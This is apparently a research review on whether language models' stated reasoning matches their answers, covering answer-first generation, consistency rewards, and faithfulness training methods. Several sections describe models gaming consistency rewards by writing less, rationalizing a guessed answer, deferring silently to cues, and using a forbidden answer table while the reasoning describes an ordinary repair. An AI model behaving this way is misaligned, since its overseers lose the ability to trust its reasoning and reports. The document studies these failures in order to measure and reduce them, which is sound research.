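Diffusion language models learn by filling in hidden tokens, much as in Kitouni and colleagues' method. They can write tokens in any order, but they don't necessarily choose a good one. *Answer First, Reason Later*, a study from August 2026, recorded when each token became permanent. It counted a response as answer-first if the final answer became permanent before half of the reasoning displayed above it did. In such a response, a reader sees reasoning followed by an answer, but the model wrote much of that reasoning when it could no longer change the answer.

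When allowed 512 tokens, LLaDA-8B answered before reasoning in 74 percent of its responses to competition mathematics problems. On GSM8K, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which helps left-to-right models reason before answering, raised the share of answer-first responses from 15.9 to 24.5 percent.

The researchers then allowed the model to fix tokens only within 16 places of the leftmost blank, which forced it to write roughly from left to right. With the step-by-step prompt, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.3 to 83.2 percent. With the plainer prompt, the restriction corrected 59.5 percent of the errors in answer-first responses and 16.4 percent of the other errors. On the competition problems, it raised accuracy by 9.3 points when the model had room for 256 tokens, but by only 0.4 points when it had room for 1,024. With room for 1,024 tokens, the model wrote little reasoning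 after its answer even without the restriction.

That restriction changes the order of the whole response, so the study also tested delaying only the answer. It turned GSM8K questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and reserved one position at the end for the answer letter, which the model couldn't fill until about halfway through generation. For comparison, the study delayed a single reasoning token that the model would otherwise have fixed at about the same time as the answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

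| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 90.6 |
| Dream-7B | 55.3 | 55.8 | 69.7 |

Delaying the answer helped all three models, but delaying a reasoning token made little difference. This may be because the answer ends the problem, but the comparison can't rule out that the answer is just an unusually influential token. Reserving a place for the answer also made the models answer unnaturally early. Dream-7B filled that place in the first 1 percent of the process, whereas it normally settled on its answer to a competition problem about 42 percent of the way through.

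The delay changes how the model writes and involves no new training. The study measured writing order and answer accuracy, but didn't check whether the reasoning agreed with the answer. If a diffusion model writes its reasoning around a wrong answer it has already settled on, the two might agree perfectly.

### Would lookahead training reduce mismatches?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether lookahead training makes a model's answers agree more often with its reasoning. The studies of multi-token prediction, registers, token order and order-free training report accuracy, and higher accuracy doesn't guarantee fewer mismatches.

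One reason to doubt that the results would carry over to answer-first replies is the distance between the answer and the end of the explanation. A model trained to predict the next four tokens might have to anticipate "No, 2027 is not" when it chooses its opening, but the calculation that determines the answer could come 100 tokens later. Training the model to predict more tokens may not help. Zuhri and colleagues trained a small model to predict 16 tokens and found that the loss was higher for each token further ahead. The hundredth token of an explanation is hard to predict mostly because the wording is hard to guess, which has little to do with whether the answer is yes or no.

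Their own method has a similar limit, even though they set its window to the full length of the training text. Whatever the window's size, the softmax reduces a token's weight by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra place ahead, so the next five tokens receive about 99 percent of the total weight. This may be why windows from 4 to 4,096 tokens gave broadly similar benchmark results.

A short prediction window can still work. With 500,000 training examples, Huang, Zhou and colleagues got perfect accuracy on star graphs with two paths of five nodes using a model that predicted only two tokens at a time. A model can learn a backward step near the end of the path and reuse it earlier in the path. But every step in a star graph applies the same operation to a list in the prompt, while an explanation may need a different operation at each step and has no known goal to work backward from.

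Training a model to predict further ahead could also make it better at rationalizing, or finding arguments for an answer it has already settled on. Next-token training on text that gives the answer first already encourages explanations that defend that answer, and lookahead training could strengthen this tendency without making the initial answers more accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme and then write a line of verse that leads to it, and the same ability could be used to construct an argument for a wrong answer.

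The inconsistency rate would then be misleading. In the earlier example of yes-or-no questions, 80 percent of explanations defended the opening answer whatever the facts. The table shows how two possible effects of lookahead training would change the results:

| Effect of training | Inconsistency rate (%) | Wrong opening answers (%) | Explanations that reach the right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
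| None | 8.4 | 40 | 66 |
| Better foresight: fewer wrong openings | 3.6 | 10 | 90 |
| Better rationalizing: 95 percent of explanations defend the opening | 2.1 | 40 | 61.5 |

Rationalizing gives the lowest inconsistency rate, although the answers are no better than before and the explanations are worse.

Lookahead training is less useful when the reasoning comes before the answer, because the reasoning is already in the text and the model doesn't have to anticipate it. If the model works out "true" and then writes "false", the problem is in how it uses what it has written. Lookahead training might make the last steps of the reasoning prepare the answer better, but the star-graph results give no evidence that it would correct a bias towards "false" or stop a user's objection from changing the answer.

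### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on the same answer-first examples. The first copy would use the next-token loss, and the second would use multi-token prediction. The third would have to predict, at the start of the response, which answer the explanation will imply, so that the distance and wording of the explanation no longer matter. The fourth would have an extra prediction task that takes similar compute but is unrelated to the explanation, to check that any benefit comes from looking ahead.

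The questions should have yes-or-no answers that a program can check, with each correct half the time. The flight questions from the snowballing study would work if half of the trips were possible. The examples should vary in the distance from the opening to the decisive step, perhaps 5, 20 or 100 tokens. If the window is the problem, multi-token prediction should help only at the shortest distance, while predicting the implied answer should help at all three.

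The researchers would record how often the opening answer is correct, how often the answer implied by the explanation is correct, and how often the two differ. They would also replace some correct opening answers with wrong ones and let the model continue. If lookahead training improves foresight, the models should open with the correct answer more often and defend the planted errors no more often. If it mainly improves rationalizing, the two answers should differ less often while the opening answers stay as inaccurate as before, and the models should defend more of the planted errors.

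The test would need about 2,700 responses from each model to detect a fall in the inconsistency rate from 8.4 to 6.4 percent with 80 percent reliability. The researchers should repeat the training several times because results vary between runs. They should also compare the lookahead objective with a simpler change by training one copy on the same examples with the explanation moved before the answer. A similar reordering worked on star graphs, where GPT-2 Large solved every graph on which it was tested once the path was reversed.

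## Rewarding agreement between reasoning and answer

An answer-only reward leaves many mismatches in place because the scoring rule never compares a response's answer with its reasoning. A consistency reward adds that comparison. For reasoning *r* and answer *a*, the total reward becomes

*R* = *R*(answer) + *λC*(*r*, *a*),

where *C* is high when the answer agrees with the reasoning and *λ* sets how much agreement counts. Several groups have trained models this way since 2025 and measured the effect on mismatches, which nobody appears to have done for lookahead objectives. The main difficulty is computing *C*. A program can compare an answer with an answer key, but it can't easily tell what a paragraph of reasoning implies.

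### Three ways to score agreement

The most flexible method is to use another language model as a judge. The judge can check whether the reasoning and answer agree. Alternatively, it can read only the reasoning and name the answer it implies, and a program then compares that answer with the stated one. Judging every response during training is slow and, with a commercial model, expensive.

A small classifier takes less compute to run than a large judge. Researchers have the judge label many responses once, train the classifier to predict those labels, and use only the classifier during reinforcement learning. The classifier learns the judge's mistakes and makes some of its own.

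Researchers can also reward agreement without a reader, by using the earlier test with shuffled answer options. A response gets a higher reward if the model chooses the same option again from the same reasoning.

### CORA's classifier

Cao and colleagues use a classifier in their method, CORA. GPT-5 had already judged responses from their answer-only training runs, and they selected about 90,000 of these responses, spread across tasks, training stages and verdicts. They used 80 percent to train ModernBERT-large, a small language model suited to classifying text, and the rest to test it.

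The classifier receives the question and reasoning as a premise and the sentence "The final answer is: *a*" as a hypothesis. It estimates the probability *p* that the hypothesis follows from the premise, and the consistency reward is *λp*. On the test examples, its label matched GPT-5's in 97 percent of cases for puzzles, 89 percent for visual perception and 81 percent for mathematics.

Ordinary GRPO would add this reward to the reward for correctness and format, then normalize the total. CORA normalizes the two rewards separately within each group and adds the results:

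*A*ᵢ = *α* (*T*ᵢ − mean of *T*) / (standard deviation of *T*) + *β* (*K*ᵢ − mean of *K*) / (standard deviation of *K*).

Here *T* is the task reward, which covers correctness and format, and *K* is the consistency reward. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *α* was 1. *β* was 0.5 for mathematics and puzzles and 0.05 for perception.

Suppose GRPO samples four responses in the right format, one of each kind, and the classifier is certain and correct about all of them. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the advantages are as follows:

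| Response | Task reward | Consistency reward | Advantage, answer-only | Advantage, CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and mismatched | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 |
| Right and matched | 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 + 0.5 = +1.5 |
| Wrong and matched | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Wrong and mismatched | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 |

An answer-only reward treats right answers the same whether or not they match their reasoning, while CORA reinforces those that match three times as strongly. Because *α* is larger than *β*, correctness still matters more than agreement, so training makes right answers more likely even when they contradict their reasoning and wrong answers less likely even when they agree with it.

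The consistency reward has more influence when every answer in the group is equally good. If all four responses are right but only two have reasoning that matches their answer, an answer-only reward gives every response an advantage of zero, whereas CORA gives the matched responses +0.5 and the others −0.5. Agreement can therefore keep improving after the model has learned to answer a question correctly. But the advantages are the same if all four responses are wrong, so on questions that are too hard for the model, training favors wrong answers that match their reasoning.

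Adding the two rewards before normalizing would double these values, because totals of 1.5 and 1 normalize to +1 and −1. Cao and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The inconsistency rate fell to about 0.5 percent on two of the five tests, but accuracy was lower than with CORA on all five and lower than with the answer-only reward on three. They argue that late in training the responses in a group differ little in correctness, so differences in their total reward come mostly from the consistency reward.

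Separate normalization magnifies trivial differences. Classifier probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98 produce the same advantages as 1, 1, 0 and 0. It also cancels *λ*, since multiplying every consistency reward in a group by the same number doesn't change the advantages. The researchers gradually reduced *λ* for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on perception and mathematics, but by their formulas this makes practically no difference until *λ* falls to 0.05 and they switch the reward off. On perception, they switch it off about 100 steps after switching it on.

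### Gains and failures

The researchers trained the same four models with and without the consistency reward. With the reward, mismatches were rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and test, and accuracy was higher in 15. The table shows some of the best and worst results, in percent.

| Model | Test | Inconsistency rate, answer-only | Inconsistency rate, CORA | Accuracy, answer-only | Accuracy, CORA |
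|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | PuzzleVQA | 16.29 | 3.37 | 76.10 | 76.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVision | 15.80 | 8.28 | 12.99 | 17.00 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | PuzzleVQA | 30.21 | 5.03 | 77.00 | 81.95 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MathVista | 10.05 | 15.08 | 59.40 | 61.30 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | MathVision | 46.96 | 54.78 | 15.36 | 11.71 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | PuzzleVQA | 100 | 99.90 | 51.10 | 63.35 |

The two models with 7 billion parameters became more consistent on every test, but the smallest model got worse on MathVision in both respects. Cao and colleagues suggest that the reward has little to reinforce when a small model's reasoning is incomplete or empty. Almost all of the smallest model's responses to the puzzles were inconsistent, so a group would rarely contain a consistent one to reward.

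They also argue that lower inconsistency goes with higher accuracy. But the smallest model's accuracy on PuzzleVQA rose by 12 points while its inconsistency rate hardly changed, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B became more accurate on MathVista even though its inconsistency rate rose. Something else must have contributed to these gains, perhaps variation between training runs.

Sorting Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses by type gives a clearer picture of what the reward changed. The table shows the percentage of responses of each type.

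| Type of response | PuzzleVQA, answer-only | PuzzleVQA, CORA | MathVision, answer-only | MathVision, CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | 62.6 | 73.6 | 9.1 | 15.5 |
| Consistent and wrong | 21.0 | 22.7 | 30.2 | 53.8 |
| Inconsistent and right | 12.9 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Inconsistent and wrong | 3.6 | 1.0 | 59.2 | 29.8 |

On the puzzles, right answers now came with reasoning that supported them, but the share of right answers barely changed. On MathVision, where the breakdown again has far more inconsistent responses than the main results, most of the new consistent responses were wrong. Agreement between the reasoning and the answer gave readers no more reason than before to trust the answer. On three of the five tests, the share of consistent responses that were right fell slightly, for example from 74.8 to 73.2 percent on MathVista.

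### ACRE's shuffled options

Huang and colleagues use shuffling in their method, ACRE. The model answers again after the shuffle, and this second answer helps determine the reward for its first response. In the last column of the table, we assume that a correct first answer is itself worth 1.

| First answer | Second answer | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
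| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Same wrong option | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Different wrong option | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the options are (A) 24 and (B) 48, and the reasoning ends "the area is 24, so the answer is A". After shuffling, A is 48. A model that goes by the number chooses 24 again and gets a reward of 2, while a model that copies the letter chooses 48 and gets 1.9, only slightly less. The rule makes a larger difference when the reasoning is sound but the first answer is wrong. If the model chooses the right option on its second attempt, the response gets 0.9, whereas an answer-only reward would give it 0.

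ACRE raised average accuracy from 61.5 to 63.7 percent on three video tests and from 58.3 to 59.8 percent on two tests of mathematics with images. Training with ACRE took 24 percent more computing time than training with GRPO. The next table compares agreement, in percent, after GRPO and after ACRE.

| Measure | Test | GRPO | ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent according to GPT-4o-mini | MathVista | 81.3 | 87.5 |
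| Consistent according to GPT-4o-mini | MMVU | 79.7 | 82.8 |
| Same option after shuffling | MMVU | 49.8 | 74.6 |
| Same option after shuffling | VideoMME | 25.6 | 29.6 |
| Same option after shuffling | TempCompass | 10.4 | 17.3 |

Most of the accuracy gain doesn't seem to depend on rewarding agreement. Accuracy on MMVU was 60.8 percent with plain GRPO, 65.6 percent with the 0.9, and 64.5 percent when the researchers raised the 0.9 to 1, which made the bonus the same for one right answer as for two. The 65.6 percent is probably a little high, because the researchers compared settings by their accuracy on MMVU, a test they also report results on.

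On MMVU, shuffling the options seems to detect mostly attachment to option letters rather than contradictions. ACRE raised agreement after shuffling by 25 points but agreement as rated by a judge by only 3, and the answer-only reward had moved the two measures in opposite directions. When reasoning names both an option and its old letter, shuffling makes the text ambiguous, and a model that follows the letter is still following part of its reasoning.

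Researchers could remove the ambiguity by replacing each letter in the reasoning with the option's text before shuffling, though a model that ignored its reasoning would still pass. ACRE nevertheless improved judged agreement, which its reward did not measure. On MathVista, agreement with ACRE was higher than before GRPO training. Human experts judged 45 of 50 responses consistent with ACRE, compared with 41 with GRPO.

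### CLARity's exam questions

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CLARITY*, used a language model as the judge and worked with text-only exam questions in law and medicine. Some of the law questions have several correct options. With an answer-only reward, mismatches on these questions rose from 7 to 31 percent of responses during training. The researchers distinguish three kinds:

- over-exclusion: the reasoning rejects every option, but the answer includes one or more of them
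- over-selection: the reasoning accepts several options, but the answer gives only some of them
- dissociated answer: the reasoning settles on certain options, but the answer gives an unrelated one

Over-selection and dissociated answers accounted for most of the rise.

The training has two stages. The first uses 500 questions and rewards the model for discussing the options one at a time, whether or not its answer is right. This gives the judge explicit verdicts to read. The second stage uses the remaining questions and lets the model structure its reasoning in any way. The model gets a reward of 1 for choosing exactly the right options and a penalty of 1 if the judge finds that the reasoning has no clear verdicts or that its verdicts don't match the answer.

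The judge is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with no special training in law or medicine. It reads the question and the reasoning, but not the answer, and lists the options that are correct according to the reasoning. It can detect that the reasoning rules out B without determining whether "B is invalid" is legally correct. When Lin and colleagues instead used the same model to look for any error in the reasoning, the training worked no better than with an answer-only reward.

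This rule gives agreement more weight than CORA does. For the four responses in the earlier example, the rewards are 0 for right and mismatched, 1 for right and matched, 0 for wrong and matched, and −1 for wrong and mismatched. The advantages are then 0, +1.41, 0 and −1.41, so a right answer that contradicts its reasoning gets no reinforcement.

CLARity also splits easy questions into separate statements and regroups these into new questions that ask which statements are correct. In the original questions, recognizing one option can be enough to settle the others, and regrouping removes that shortcut. The table shows the average results for law and medicine, in percent.

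| Training | Consistent | Right | Right and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only reward | 75.3 | 61.1 | 51.4 |
| Regrouped questions only | 82.2 | 61.1 | 55.1 |
| Two-stage consistency training only | 91.6 | 59.3 | 56.0 |
| Both (CLARity) | 91.8 | 61.3 | 58.9 |

Lin and colleagues report a 7.5-point gain in accuracy, counting only correct answers with consistent reasoning. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, and consistency training alone lowered it by 1.8 points. Regrouping the questions made responses more consistent even without a consistency reward, probably because a model that can't rely on shortcuts has to use its reasoning.

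The law results resemble those of CORA. Among 2,114 responses, right answers with inconsistent reasoning fell from 285 to 42, while wrong answers with consistent reasoning rose from 513 to 840. Experts who had passed the professional exams also rated 50 responses in each field on a five-point scale. Average scores rose from 3.3 to 3.5 for the soundness of the reasoning and from 3.1 to 3.2 for readability, which are small differences for a sample of that size.

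### Likelihoods, resampling and shared words

Another way to score agreement is to measure how likely a model is to give the stated answer after the reasoning. *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions about the next step in a filmed activity, such as cooking. It keeps a reference model, a slowly updated copy of the one in training, and computes the average probability this copy gives to the answer's tokens after the reasoning. Among responses with the right answer, those that score at least about as high as the group's average earn a bonus of 0.5. Probabilities above 0.95 count as 0.95, so raising them further has no benefit.

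The bonus goes only to right answers, so it doesn't encourage wrong answers that match their reasoning. It also doesn't help a response that reasons well and then gives the wrong answer. The method drops GRPO's penalty for moving too far from the original model, and the researchers tested that change separately. The table shows accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar activities and the share of responses that GPT-4.1 judged consistent, all in percent.

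| Training | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.3 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| GRPO without the penalty | 55.4 | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| Bonus if the reference model's own answer is right | 55.2 | 49.4 | 86.4 |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0 | 53.4 | 82.4 |

About half of the improvement in agreement came from dropping the penalty, before any reward for consistency was added. The penalty applies to every token, and Chen and colleagues argue that it restricts the reasoning more than the much shorter answer. In the version in the third row, the reference model writes a new answer from the reasoning, and the response earns the bonus if that answer is right. This version had the highest agreement but lower accuracy than GRPO-CARE, which the researchers attribute to randomness in the new answers.

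Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, score reasoning by whether it keeps leading to the same answer. They cut the reasoning off partway, add slight noise to the image, and have the model finish it several times. The fewer different answers the model gives, the higher the reward. The best results came from keeping 80 percent of the reasoning and finishing it four times. Average accuracy on six tests rose from 63.6 to 64.5 percent with GRPO and from 57.8 to 65.5 percent with another algorithm, RLOO, though without this reward RLOO had done worse than supervised fine-tuning.

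The algorithm, as the researchers write it, leaves the original answer out of the comparison. A response could therefore earn the full reward even if its stated answer differed from every new one. A model whose answer was fixed before it reasoned would also do well, because it would give that answer however the reasoning continued. Wang and colleagues had people check the reasoning behind right answers, and the number of faulty cases per 100 fell from 25.0 with the original model to 21.2 with the trained one. Ordinary reinforcement learning might have produced the same improvement, because this check compared the trained model only with the original.

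Two studies of models that answer questions about sound recordings use a consistency reward alongside several others. Fan, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, describe a model that counted three telephone rings in its reasoning and then answered 2. Their reward measures how many words the reasoning shares with the answer and with the question. It can't detect negation, since "this is not a military parade" contains every word of the answer "a military parade". Adding the reward raised accuracy from 74.6 to 75.2 percent on 1,000 questions, a difference of six questions.

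In *Escape the Language Prior*, Xiao, Shao and colleagues (2026) use a judge model with 30 billion parameters to penalize reasoning that contradicts itself or breaks off early. The total reward gives a correct answer a weight of 2, and consistency and format a weight of 1 each. The main experiments vary other parts of the method, so they don't show what the consistency reward contributes.

### Earning the reward without reasoning better

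A model can avoid contradicting itself by writing very little. Lin and colleagues tested for this most directly. When they left out the first stage of training, responses became much shorter, more of them treated the options as a whole, and a language model judged their quality to be lower. The model couldn't leave its reasoning empty, because the judge penalizes reasoning without clear verdicts, but it could avoid the penalty by giving only a verdict on each option.

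A weak judge makes this worse. Of the responses that the much larger DeepSeek-V3 marked as inconsistent, the 7-billion-parameter judge caught 94 percent, a 1.5-billion-parameter version 40 percent, and a 0.5-billion-parameter version 21 percent. Training with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge led to simpler, more superficial reasoning. Replacing the judge with fixed text patterns lowered accuracy by 11.4 percent and led to short responses written to fit the patterns.

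A model can also earn the same reward by keeping its guess and changing the reasoning to suit it. This may have happened in the example with the traffic cone and the trailer. After CORA training, the model again wrote that the cone looked smaller, but it concluded from the cone's size and position that it was closer rather than farther away, which matched its answer. The new response is consistent and correct, and Cao and colleagues present it as an improvement. But looking smaller is no reason to think that an object is closer, so the model seems to have adjusted its conclusion to fit the answer.

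Another example looks more like real progress. When asked which of three shapes a kangaroo was inside, the model described the picture incorrectly before training and correctly afterward. On the puzzles, right answers with inconsistent reasoning fell by 10 points while accuracy stayed about the same. This could mean that the model learned to reason its way to answers it used to guess, or that it learned to write better justifications for the same guesses.

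None of these studies appears to have tested which of the two happened. A test would require changing the reasoning or inserting a wrong answer, then checking what the model writes next. The incentive to rationalize should be even stronger in answer-first replies, because the answer is already in the text and only the explanation can still change.

The third problem is that the judge or classifier makes errors. CORA's classifier recognized 76 percent of the inconsistent responses in mathematics and wrongly flagged 14 percent of the consistent ones. If 160 of 1,000 responses are inconsistent, it will catch about 121 of them and also flag about 117 consistent ones, so nearly half of the responses it penalizes will be consistent. The puzzle classifier makes far fewer errors, which may be one reason CORA worked better on puzzles.

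A more capable judge doesn't necessarily give better results. When Cao and colleagues replaced their classifier with GPT-4o-mini, the trained model's inconsistency rate on visual perception fell from 7.36 to 5.95 percent. But accuracy also fell, from 78.2 to 75.3 percent, which was below the 77.8 percent achieved without any consistency reward, and more responses were consistent but wrong. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge influenced its verdicts. They did not test this, and stronger pressure to agree could have had the same effect.

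The choice of evaluator can also affect the measured improvement. GPT-5 supplied the labels for CORA's classifier and also judged the final results, so a model that learned to produce errors that GPT-5 misses would appear to have improved. Lin and colleagues used different models for the reward and the evaluation. They also compared the evaluator, DeepSeek-V3, with a human annotator on 100 responses from each field and found a correlation of 0.61. Random evaluator errors would tend to hide an improvement, but a systematic bias toward explicit verdicts could exaggerate one, because CLARity trains the model to write them.

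## Training answers to depend on the reasoning

A model can earn a consistency reward by keeping its guess and adjusting the reasoning to fit. Researchers have therefore begun to train for two stronger properties: the answer should change when the reasoning changes, and the reasoning should let a reader predict the model's answers to altered questions. For instance, if a model recommends walking because the car wash is only 100 meters away, it should recommend driving when it is 10 kilometers away.

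Neither property requires the answer to be correct. A model that depends more on its reasoning will also depend more on the mistakes in it, so this kind of training can lower accuracy.

### Predicting the answer to an altered question

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train for the second property. They take a two-option question and add a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favors one option. The altered question is the same question without the cue. Training then works as follows:

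1. The model answers both versions.
2. A second model, the simulator, receives the version with the cue, the first model's reasoning and answer, and the version without the cue. It predicts how the first model answered the version without the cue.
3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it is wrong, an untrained copy of the first model rewrites the reasoning to be open about the cue, with up to 10 attempts to make the simulator predict correctly.
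4. Training makes faithful reasoning *r*⁺ more likely and unfaithful reasoning *r*⁻ less likely.

Apart from a small constant, the loss for one question is

−*R* log *p*(*r*⁺, *a*⁺ | *q*) − 0.4*R* log(1 − *p*(*r*⁻, *a*⁻ | *q*)).

The weight *R* depends on comparing two simulators that see the same information, except that only one sees the reasoning. If only one of them predicts correctly, the reasoning has either helped or misled the simulator that saw it, and *R* is 5.

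One user asked whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a husband's last donut, and added that they thought the answer was no. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered no before and after training. Before training, its reasoning noted the user's opinion but presented the answer as a moral judgment. After training, it argued that eating the donut was unacceptable, added "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered no. A reader can tell from this that the model would have answered yes if the user hadn't given an opinion. But a judge who overlooks the sentence about adjusting the response could count this more faithful response as a mismatch, because the moral argument alone implies yes.

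The training still lets the model defer to the user, but discourages it from doing so silently. Hase and Potts score the simulator by the geometric mean of two rates: how often it detects a cue that changed the answer, and how often it correctly reports that a cue had no effect. This score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, detection rose from 12 to 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. These figures imply that the score rose by about 58 points, more than the reported range, so they may come from a different run. A simulator that didn't see the reasoning hardly improved, so the gains came from the reasoning and not from more predictable answers. Training also worked far better than describing the test in the model's prompt, and it usually lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2 points.

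The results were much weaker when a language model wrote the altered questions, for instance by replacing "most" with "least". Prediction improved by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this was because the answers became more consistent. A further experiment suggests that the gains were small because reasoning of ordinary length can't cover every change someone might make to a question. When the researchers put the cue in the altered question instead of the original, the model learned to describe in advance how a cue would affect it, but it had to guess which cue would appear.

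Training also helped little with cues that argue against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. These cues did influence Qwen3-235B, changing 18 percent of its answers, compared with 22 percent for cues in favor of an answer. Training raised the score from 34 to 72 percent for cues in favor but only from 53 to 57 percent for cues against. The model was trained on the same four opposing cues and fitted its training examples perfectly, but this didn't carry over to new questions. Hase and Potts suspect the cause is negation, which language models have often handled badly.

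As a side effect, the weight *R* can reinforce following the cue as well as admitting it. The simulator without the reasoning is usually wrong only when the cue has changed the answer, so those cases get most of the extra weight. With a weight of 5, larger models followed cues about as often as before, but higher weights could make them follow cues more.

### Routing information through the reasoning

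Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. They start from three properties that reasoning *C* should have, given a prompt *P* and an answer *A*:

- sufficiency: the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so *H*(*A* | *C*) is low
- completeness: once we know the reasoning, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer, so *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0
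- necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer

A hint that changes the answer without appearing in the reasoning violates completeness, because information has gone straight from the prompt to the answer. The researchers tried four ways to discourage this during GRPO training with an ordinary reward:

- The update mask stops the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt while the algorithm computes an update.
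- The gradient mask allows that attention but blocks learning through it.
- The CoT gradient lets only the tokens of the reasoning contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters.
- FACT disturbs the internal representation of the prompt, which makes it less useful as a shortcut.

These changes apply only during updates. When the trained model writes an answer, it can still read the prompt.

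| Task | Shortcut | Did models still use it? | Did the reasoning reveal it more often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A professor's guess, correct 75 percent of the time | Yes, but the CoT gradient gave higher accuracy when the guess was wrong | Yes, with all four methods |
| Repairing code | A table listing the answers to the visible tests | Yes | Yes, except with the gradient mask |
| Harder mathematics | A wrong hint, absent during training | Yes, about as often as after ordinary training | Yes, with the CoT gradient, the only method tested |

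The shortcuts mostly remained but became easier to see. In the code task, models trained with every method passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32 percent of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never mentioned the table of answers. After CoT gradient training on the harder mathematics task, about 90 percent of the responses that followed the hint referred to it at least implicitly. That share declined after ordinary training. Accuracy without hints was the same.

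Reasoning can count as revealing a shortcut even if it discloses very little. In one code example, the prompt told the models not to use a table of answers, but all four models shown used one anyway. For three of them, the reasoning contained a list of ordinary bugs, an announcement of a corrected version, and then the table. An overseer can catch the shortcut, but the text around the table describes a normal repair. A model can satisfy sufficiency just by drafting its answer in the reasoning, and this can raise the other two scores as well, even if the model never explains why it chose that answer.

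The arithmetic measure has a similar weakness. It counts reasoning that contains the hinted number, but the hint was usually correct, so sound reasoning would contain that number too. A better test is to change the number in either the prompt or the reasoning and compare how much each change shifts the answer. During ordinary training, the prompt's influence grew relative to the reasoning's. With the two masks and the CoT gradient, the reasoning had about as much influence as the prompt, or more.

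The two masks are too computationally demanding for long responses, so Jia and colleagues tested only the CoT gradient on the harder mathematics. All the models had 12 billion parameters or fewer.

### Reasoning that other models can continue

If a model's answer follows from its reasoning, a different model should be able to continue from part of that reasoning and reach the same answer. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a reward. They cut a model's reasoning off after 25, 50 and 75 percent of its lines and gave each partial version, with the question, to three other models, called listeners. The reward is the number of times a listener reaches the original model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct, up to a maximum of nine.

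When the researchers summed this reward and one for correct answers, accuracy stopped improving during training. Their full method, REMUL, therefore trains the model with the listener reward first, then fine-tunes it on correct answers, computing the loss only on the answer's tokens.

The table gives averages for Qwen3-14B on four sets of reasoning problems. The third column is the percentage of cases in which the model credited a hint that had changed its answer. The last two columns are scores from the tests Lanham and colleagues introduced, and higher scores mean the answer depends more on the reasoning.

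| Training | Accuracy (%) | Credits the hint (%) | Cutting reasoning short | Planting mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0 | 63.6 | 0.389 | 0.680 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Both rewards added | 49.8 | 63.7 | 0.428 | 0.697 |
| REMUL | 53.0 | 68.4 | 0.462 | 0.728 |
| Mentioning hints only | 46.4 | 78.4 | 0.389 | 0.672 |

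Rewarding either faithfulness or accuracy alone improved that measure and worsened the other. REMUL recovered the lost accuracy and kept more than half of each gain in faithfulness. It may have lost the rest in its second stage, which, like an answer-only reward, encourages the model to contradict wrong reasoning. Sivakumaran and colleagues didn't measure how often answers and reasoning disagreed, so the table doesn't show whether this happened.

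A model could earn the listener reward by stating its answer in the first quarter of the reasoning, where every listener can copy it. The model could then answer correctly from the first few lines, which would have lowered the score for cutting reasoning short. That score rose, so the model doesn't seem to have relied on doing this. It is harder to rule out that the reward partly favors popular answers, because listeners see the question and may solve it without help. The method has no equivalent of the simulator that works without the reasoning.

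The gains are modest, and one of the four test sets has only 120 questions, so 2 percentage points there is two or three questions. With one listener chosen at random instead of several, the improvement in accuracy disappeared, and so did most or all of the improvement in crediting hints. Training on the practice problems from one test set raised accuracy on that set to 83.0 percent, but the model then credited hints less often than before any training.

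### Whether one kind of faithfulness brings the others

These studies each use their own measures, so a model could improve on one without becoming more faithful in general. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this by training a model for one measure at a time and scoring it on the others. For each question, they sampled 40 pieces of reasoning, scored them, and trained the model either to imitate the best one or to prefer it to the worst.

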